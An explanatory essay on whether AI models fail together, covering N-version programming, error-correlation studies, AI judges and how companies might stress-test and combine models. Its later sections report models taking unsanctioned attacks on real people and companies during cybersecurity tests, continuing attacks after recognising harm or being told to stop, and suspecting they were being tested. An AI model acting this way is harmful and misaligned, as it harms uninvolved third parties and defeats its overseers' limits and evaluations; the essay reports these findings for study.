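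*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the effect is typically absent when researchers train all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it that way, but in a very small model. These experiments show that removing suspicious text isn't enough to rule out rival commercial products acquiring a common fault through unrelated data, though none shows that this has happened.

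### Lineage and brand

Suppose companies P and Q adapt the same freely available base model and sell the results under their own names, and P also sells a model that it trained from scratch. A customer who buys both adapted models has two brands, but the models have the same lineage, like closely related species that tolerate the same conditions. P's two models might give better protection against a weakness in the shared base model, although an outage at P could stop both.

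*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that models' errors overlap more when they share a developer or a base architecture. A customer would therefore want to know who sells a product, which base model it comes from, and whose outputs its developer trained it on. The six companies that disclosed no basic facts about their models (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) also scored zero for disclosing which other models theirs derive from.

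### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Even models with no common ancestor may fail together. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further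 cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those cases too, so it would have been useless as a backup for the first.

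Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Testing may also catch one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. AI models that have nothing in common but the task could fail together in the same way, for example by all missing a subtle error in a program.

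Having several versions still helped. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, while a majority vote among three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed in only about one case per million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programs small classroom exercises, written without rigorous methods and accepted after too few tests. They believed better practice would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began.

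Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. The 200 tests were only a final check after the students had done their own testing. The critics preferred a study with a 64-page specification, but that specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, which Knight and Leveson argued made the versions more alike. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether those versions failed independently.

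The best support for the 1986 result comes from a NASA-led project, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs, 921,000 cases and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of those critics, John Kelly, took part. It also found that the programs did not fail independently, which makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless methods.

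The use of students is a limitation, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge, but the critics' experiments used students too. Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one problem and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence where a system must almost never fail. Michael Lyu, another critic, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which still describes the correlation of faults as a matter of debate.

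N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, but AI models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably be less independent than versions written by 27 students.

### Where models are unlike species

Individuals of the same species differ, so a drought that kills most plants of a sensitive grass may spare a few that can repopulate the pasture. Copies of an AI model, however, have identical weights. Their answers may differ in wording by chance, but an input that reliably causes an error in one copy will cause it in the rest. Running a thousand copies therefore protects a customer against a broken server, but not against a flaw in the model.

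A provider can also change every copy of a model at once. A faulty update could make the model worse for all its customers on the same day, and last month's test results may no longer apply. But the provider may be able to withdraw the update just as quickly, whereas the Caribbean reefs had no quick remedy when their urchins died. Customers who run a published model on their own computers can avoid unwanted updates.

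A surviving grass needs time to spread, but a backup model can take over immediately if there are enough computers to run it. There may not be enough if thousands of customers switch to the same backup during an outage.

Competition tends to eliminate one of two identical species, but no such ecological process keeps AI models different. Two nearly identical models can both stay on sale as long as each has customers. Developers may also copy a successful method or train on a rival's outputs, which would make their models more alike. Market competition can encourage variety if customers will pay for something new, but it rewards differences in what models can do more directly than differences in how they fail.

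Unlike a drought that hits several grasses, an attacker can search for shared weaknesses by trying many inputs on several models and keeping those that defeat them all. Models that rarely fail together on ordinary code could therefore still fail together in an attack.

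## Measuring whether AI models make the same mistakes

A company that keeps a second AI model for code review can test both models on the same programs. It needs to know how often both fail on the same program, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If the company relies on one model to get right what the other gets wrong, joint failures need to be rare. If it runs both models and investigates whenever they disagree, their wrong answers also need to differ, because it won't notice a mistake that both make.

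Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same cases more often than their error rates alone predict. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. If each model has an error rate of p and their error correlation is r, both fail on this share of cases:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When one model fails, the other also fails 55% of the time. The formula is the same as the earlier one for two grasses that share some of their droughts, with the correlation r in place of c.

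Correlations are harder to interpret when error rates differ. If one model fails on 5% of cases and another on 20%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.46. At that value, the weaker model fails on every case the stronger one fails on, so it can't correct any of the stronger model's mistakes.

Now suppose the cases are multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that each fail on 10% of questions, independently, and pick wrong options at random will give the same wrong answer to 0.33% of all questions. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5 and they pick the same wrong option in 60% of their joint failures, they will give the same wrong answer to 3.3% of all questions, ten times as many.

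### More than 350 models on the same questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, and Helm, run by Stanford researchers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
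|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

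They then estimated how much each shared characteristic added to the agreement rate, holding the others constant.

| What the two models had in common | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +7 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| Same base architecture | +8 percentage points | Not known for many models |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5 percentage points | +14 percentage points |

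Accurate models therefore tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared provider, although some of accuracy's effect may come from shared architectures that the researchers couldn't identify. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because the calculation treats all 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face as separate observations even though each model appears in 348 of them.

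The third data set came from a task closer to real work, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was higher for pairs that matched the human ratings more closely.

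That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. If the human rater is too generous to a candidate, every model that rates them correctly will seem too harsh. If two models made unrelated errors, each as large as the rater's own, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

### What shared mistakes do to judging and hiring

Developers often use one model as a judge to mark another's answers. A judge that relies on its own answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose the judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right and fails 16 of the same questions as the judge. A stronger model gets 90 right and fails 8 of the same questions as the judge. Each model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions they both fail.

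| | True score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 66 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 83 |

The judge cut the gap between the two models from 30 points to 17. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The judges also tended to favour models from their own provider.

To study hiring, the researchers simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. If they all used one model in the same way, they would all reject the same 75%. Some applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so rejection by every employer is not necessarily a mistake.

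In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, correlated rankings helped some applicants. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Employers did worst in this case because they were less likely to hire the applicants the human raters preferred. They did best with the latest model from each company. These models had more correlated errors than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate.

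### Correcting for accuracy

Raw agreement between models is misleading because good models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

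Chance agreement is how often two independent models, each as accurate as its counterpart in the pair being compared, would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question, it is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If their error correlation is 0.5 and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, they are both right on 85.5% of all questions and give the same wrong answer on 3.3%. Observed agreement is then 0.888, and CAPA is 0.40. If they never gave the same wrong answer, CAPA would be 0.22. CAPA therefore depends both on how often the models fail together and on how often their wrong answers match.

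CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option. One model might give option A 51% and option B 49%, while another gives the reverse. Comparing only their top answers would count this as complete disagreement. CAPA counts it as about half an agreement, because answers drawn at random with those probabilities would match about half the time.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another. This trend appeared on two collections of multiple-choice questions and within their individual subject categories, so it was not due to any single subject.

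All nine AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded against an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. A customer who chooses a judge from a different company may therefore still get one that shares the mistakes of the model it is judging.

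### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

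Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 10% to 20%, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Jiang and colleagues caution that this range is a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found a typical similarity of 70% to 72%. Much of the reported similarity may therefore come from answering the same request in the same style.

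Some of the effect remained, with between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scoring above 80%, compared with 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in one of the original tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People might favour rivers too, but neither study has usable human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks are much more alike than people's.

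The larger problem for someone who needs a backup is that similar answers are not necessarily wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) starts from the ecological idea of response diversity and tests whether similar answers go with shared failures. It compares 38 models' answers to Jiang's open requests with the same models' mistakes on ten separate tests. Its measure of shared failure is 0 when models fail alike no more often than chance predicts. This measure averaged 0.141 for the fifth of model pairs whose open answers were most similar in meaning, and 0.139 for the fifth whose answers were least similar.

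A measure based on file compression did better. If a program can compress two texts much further together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order. After an adjustment for how often each character occurs, shared failure fell from 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most shared patterns to 0.086 in the fifth with the fewest. Tieman and Markou only observed these differences, so the result doesn't show that choosing models with different writing patterns would prevent joint failures.

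### Measurements on recent models

Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now out of date. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the preferred answer was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because there were only two answers to choose from, models that erred on the same case always made the same mistake.

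The researchers express the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The same averaging limited how much extra grasses could steady a pasture. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone.

Five small, freely available models had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another, and 0.07 with six leading models that included these three. The low correlation with the leading models overstates how well the small models would back them up, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. The reported averages imply that when one leading model erred, another leading model would also err about 50% of the time, and a small model about 43% of the time.

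Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mixture of mostly easy tests. The average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On harder questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Using models from two providers therefore helped only slightly.

Other tasks give very different results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models estimated the strength of statistical relationships. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) covers 62 tasks on which Claude and Gemini performed best.

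| Study | Models | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 |
| Chen | 15 models | Mostly easy questions | 0.46 |
| Chen | The same 15 models | Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.38 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 |
| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash | Estimating statistical relationships | 0.96 |
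| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude, Gemini | 62 tasks | 0.12 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because some depend only on whether an answer was right and others on the size of the error. In the study in the last row, the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another, while the two best models' errors were almost independent, so accurate models do not always share their mistakes. A customer would need to measure the correlation on her own task.

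### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails together. If models A, B and C each fail on two questions out of four, and each pair fails together on exactly one, all three could fail together on one question or on none.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of models | A, B and C fail | A fails | B fails | C fails |
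| Second set of models | A and B fail | A and C fail | B and C fail | None fails |

The two rows have identical error rates and correlations, but in only one of them does every model fail the same question. Chen therefore counted the questions that every model failed. In a larger test with 330 open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about 2.1%. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five. These counts are small, so the true rates could be considerably higher or lower.

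### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and they all appear to make the same mistake. This problem grows as models improve, because errors in the key then account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors. The table assumes that each question has two possible answers, that models fail independently, and that the key is wrong on 5% of questions.

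| True error rate of each model | Apparent error rate | Apparent error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.45 |

Wrong answer keys could therefore produce some of the link between accuracy and correlated errors. They would also inflate CAPA, because they lower the models' measured accuracy and so lower the agreement expected by chance. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues correct for this in their main results.

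Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately reversing up to 10% of them. The average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the models they tested were small and right only 63% of the time, and at that accuracy the table shows almost no expected effect, so the test provides little evidence about the three leading models. If 5% of the original labels were wrong, three independent judges with true error rates of just over 3% would have apparent error rates of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, almost exactly what the researchers measured.

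That possibility is not evidence that the labels are wrong. On a second data set, about the safety of answers, the same three models had a correlation of 0.60 and were right 71% of the time. Labelling errors could explain that result only if almost a quarter of the labels were wrong. This is less likely, though people disagree about which answer is safer. The best check would be for experts, without seeing the official answers, to re-mark the questions that the leading models get wrong together.

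### Hard questions and tempting mistakes

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others, even if the models share no training data. Knight and Leveson suspected this of their separately written programs. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. Two models each fail on 2% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and within each kind they fail independently. Both then fail on 6.4% of all questions, compared with about 1% if every question were equally hard, and their error correlation is 0.62.

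Goel and colleagues checked for this and found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains their trend. Hossain and colleagues used small models' failures as a measure of difficulty. When they allowed for difficulty, the average correlation between leading models stayed at 0.47 on the first data set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. This is only partly reassuring, because the questions that small models get wrong may not be the ones that are hard for leading models.

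Models are also more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Kim and colleagues compare agreement with random choice among the wrong options, and acknowledge that a more accurate model may be more likely to choose a wrong answer that is nearly right. If two unrelated models each choose the same wrong option in 70% of their errors and split the rest evenly between two others, they will agree on 53.5% of joint failures. Random choice would give a third, and 53.5% is not far below the 60% on Helm.

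To correct for tempting wrong answers, Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair's wrong answers would match on each question. The average pair still shared more failures than this estimate predicted. The correction does not account for differences in difficulty between questions, which may explain part of the remaining excess. It may also remove too much, because a mistake that all 38 models learned from the same web pages would look like a tempting answer.

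*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* gives an example of a mistake that comes partly from the task. The models tended to report how a variable relates to an outcome on its own, when the task called for its effect with other variables held constant. After the researchers removed this shared discrepancy, the correlations between the models' errors fell on real data sets whose variables overlapped, but remained on a randomised test.

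These explanations matter less to a customer than to a researcher. If two models miss the same bug because it is hard to find, the customer is no better protected than if they had learned from the same text. But the cause affects what she should do. A model with different training might catch a bug that the others miss because of a shared gap in their data, while a bug that is simply hard to find may require a better model or a human reviewer.

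### Multiple choice and real work

The leaderboard results from Kim and colleagues and the trend reported by Goel and colleagues both come from multiple-choice questions, which both teams acknowledge as a limitation. The format can hide questions that no model knows how to answer, because a model guessing among four options still has a one-in-four chance of being right. If 50 models guessed independently, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million.

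Chen gave models the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, since a few models might pick the incorrect official answer from a list by luck but would be unlikely to write it unprompted. The comparison is still good evidence that a multiple-choice test can make a group of models look safer than it is.

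Forecasting questions need no answer options or answer key, because events settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical of human forecasters. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.78, after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong at once, but this applies to people as well.

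A code reviewer has to find errors that nobody has listed, in programs much longer than an exam question. The résumé ratings, the forecasts and Chen's programming problems resemble this work more than multiple-choice questions do, but they still test models on short, separate cases. Tieman and Markou also tested models without the memory and tools that many commercial products add. Those additions could make two models' failures more or less alike.

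## Testing AI models under changed conditions and choosing a mix

A company that uses AI for code review could choose a backup model whose mistakes overlap least with those of its usual model. But overlap measured on one fixed set of programs doesn't show response diversity, which is about how the models respond when conditions change.

Suppose there are two pairs of AI models, and each model misses 10% of the errors in ordinary code. The misses are independent in the first pair and have a correlation of 0.5 in the second. The company then adopts an unfamiliar programming language. Both models in the first pair now miss half the errors, still independently. In the second pair, one model misses half and the other still misses 10%.

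| | Errors both models miss in ordinary code | Errors both models miss in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1% | 25% |
| Second pair | 5.5% | 10% at most |

Based on the overlap on ordinary code, the company would have chosen the first pair, which does worse after the change. Shared mistakes are still a useful warning, since models that learned the same misconception may also share weaknesses nobody has tested. But to find out how the models respond to a change, someone has to make the change and measure the result.

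### Designing the test

The company first defines the task, including what counts as finding an error, and measures how well each model does it under ordinary conditions. It then applies several specified disturbances and records how much each model's score changes from its baseline.

| Disturbance | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| New language | Translate the same programs into the language the company plans to adopt |
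| Longer programs | Place the same errors in programs 10 and 100 times as long |
| Misleading text | Add comments that describe faulty code as already approved |
| Update | Rerun the original programs whenever a provider changes its model |
| Outage | Block access to one provider, or one cloud company, for a day |

If the company uses the same errors in every test, a lower score reflects the new conditions rather than harder errors. It should test more than one program length, because a model may perform well until a program exceeds the amount of text it can handle, then fail abruptly. It should also test likely combinations, such as long programs in the new language, and use the same tools and instructions as in daily work. If it publishes its test programs, developers may train later models on them, and the scores will then overstate how well those models perform under changed conditions.

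Small tests can detect only large differences. With 100 errors in each condition, a measured fall from 90% to 70% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A test of that size can distinguish a 20-point fall from a 2-point fall, but not from an 18-point fall. With 1,000 errors in each condition, the margin is about 3 points.

### When one resistant model is enough

Suppose the test gives these results for the new language:

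| | Errors found before | Errors found after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Model B | 88% | 70% | −18 points |
| Model C | 85% | 83% | −2 points |

Response divergence is 0, because all three models get worse, and the mean response is −13.3 points. Yet a company that notices the problem and switches from A to C still finds 83% of errors, down from 90%, so it keeps 92% of the function. An assessor who looked only at the divergence and the mean might miss that the models can protect one another in this way.

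Three grasses with the same figures would protect a pasture less well. If they produced 90, 88 and 85 units of biomass before a drought and 70, 70 and 83 during it, the total would fall 15%, from 263 to 223, and stay low until the resistant grass had time to spread. Biomass adds up across species, so the mean response was a good guide to stability in the ecological studies of one-way shocks. For someone who can switch between AI models, the score of the best remaining model matters more.

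Extra models add risk when every model must avoid failure, rather than just one needing to succeed. For example, if a company lets all three models release code without further checks, one bad release can take down its website. Suppose their chances of causing such a failure in a year are 20%, 18% and 2%, independently. The chance of at least one failure is then 36%, compared with 2% if the company uses only the safest model.

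The benefit of switching also depends on how quickly the company notices the problem. If the change lasts 30 days and the company switches after 5, it finds 81% of errors over the month. If it switches after 25, it finds 72%, hardly more than if it had stayed with A.

One way to notice a decline is to plant 50 known errors in the programs each week and raise an alarm whenever the model finds fewer than 39. A model that still finds 90% of errors would trigger a false alarm in about 0.3% of weeks. A model that had dropped to 70% would have an 86% chance of triggering the alarm in the first week. Comparing A's reviews with B's would be a poor substitute, because both models may get worse together.

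Even perfect switching may raise the average only slightly. If the difficult conditions apply one day in ten, A alone finds 88.0% of errors, C alone finds 84.8%, and switching between them finds 89.3%. The value of a backup therefore depends mostly on how much damage a bad day does. If the difficult conditions apply more than 28% of the time, C finds more errors overall than A, and the company could make C its usual model.

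### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

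These totals can't be compared until we know how often each model ran.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time. The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because one persistent agent took many of the actions.

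But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run could make trouble more likely in later ones. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. If one model had more of those runs than the other, its rate would be higher for that reason alone.

The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer because they averaged only nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's 21% incident rate would have no incidents in nine runs 12% of the time.

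### Eight models in the same situations

UK AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and started with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider.

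| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Brand would have been a poor guide to these results. Rates ranged from 0% to 60% among Anthropic's models and from 0% to 32% among OpenAI's, so a customer could have found very different responses among one supplier's models. Newer models were not always safer. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, which is a good reason to repeat a stress test after every upgrade.

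The two models that scored 0% may not be equally safe. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. A second set of challenges with fewer obstacles could show whether the two models differ.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models suspected that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether this explains the newer models' lower rates. The study also covers only cybersecurity challenges, and its rates measure how often models behaved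 in unsanctioned ways under pressure, not how much this differed from easier conditions.

Another experiment in the same study did vary the conditions step by step. The researchers resumed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run they observed with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often went ahead with the attack in situations where their direct answers described it as harmful. Asking models how they would respond to a disturbance therefore cannot replace observing how they do respond.

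### One contractor, several developers

A shared contractor can expose AI models from different companies to the same fault. Irregular, an independent firm that tests AI models, accidentally left internet access on in tests that were meant to have none. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark model then broke into another company's systems. Irregular described this as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic said all four of its incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access.

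In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini was working on a task about a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. By Google's account, Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage, whereas Claude continued after it realised that it was accessing real companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

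This looks like response diversity, because the models faced the same mistake and reacted differently after getting in. But the comparison relies largely on the developers' own accounts, and the number of runs is missing. That number matters because a model that entered three companies in 30 runs would have a worse record than one that entered four in 3,000.

The shared fault was in the test environment, so differences between the models couldn't have prevented it. If one contractor runs the safety tests on rival models, a mistake in its methods could make every result wrong in the same way, even though customers often treat those results as separate evidence. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July and says it has fixed it. OpenAI's incident had a different cause. An agent got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Hindustan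 Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

To search for further incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a reviewer from the same family as the models it checks might overlook the same things they did, so a second review by an unrelated model or by people would be worthwhile.

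### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour on 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis computing centre.

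Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also had problems that day. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) mentions speculation that these problems contributed to the outages, but the AI companies identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence. Another guess is that users who lost one service overloaded another.

As with the four grasses, shared causes would matter even if they were rare. Suppose each of three services is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are down together for about 32 seconds a year. That rises to more than four hours a year if 5% of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops all three.

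Cursor, a programming tool, had problems that day even though it uses models from more than one company. It attributed them to Claude and Grok. But Anthropic's outage affected some models for longer than others, so a customer who relied on a Claude model that was slow to recover could have switched to one that recovered sooner.

### Choosing a mix

A company can start with the model that performs best in ordinary conditions and find the likely disturbance that reduces its performance most. The most useful second model is the one that performs best under that disturbance, even if it ranks third or fourth in ordinary use. The company should then check what the two models share, such as a cloud provider. A third model is worth adding only if some important disturbance makes both fail.

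Each extra model costs money to test and maintain, and gives another supplier access to the company's code. Suppose a serious failure happens in 30% of years and costs 200 units without a backup or 40 with one. A backup that always works saves 48 units a year on average (0.3 × 160). If half of these failures also stop the backup, the saving falls to 24. If, in addition, switching to the backup works only 60% of the time because nobody has practised it, the saving falls to 14.4, and a backup that costs 20 units a year loses money.

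A yearly drill could change that. If it costs 2 units and raises the chance of a successful switch to 95%, the saving rises to 22.8 units and the total cost to 22. The drill should use real work, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and the backup account's usage limit may be too low. Opening the account during an emergency is also risky. On 3 September, Google reported problems with newly created API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so a company that turned to Gemini that morning might not have been able to connect.

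The mathematics problems that all 67 models failed suggest that some disturbances will cause every model to fail. A fallback without AI could combine human reviewers with conventional software that checks code against fixed rules, and the company could delay releases until the reviewers catch up. If models normally review 2,000 changes a week and people can manage only 200, the company needs to decide in advance which tenth of the changes matters most. The fallback also has to work without the cloud services whose failure it covers.

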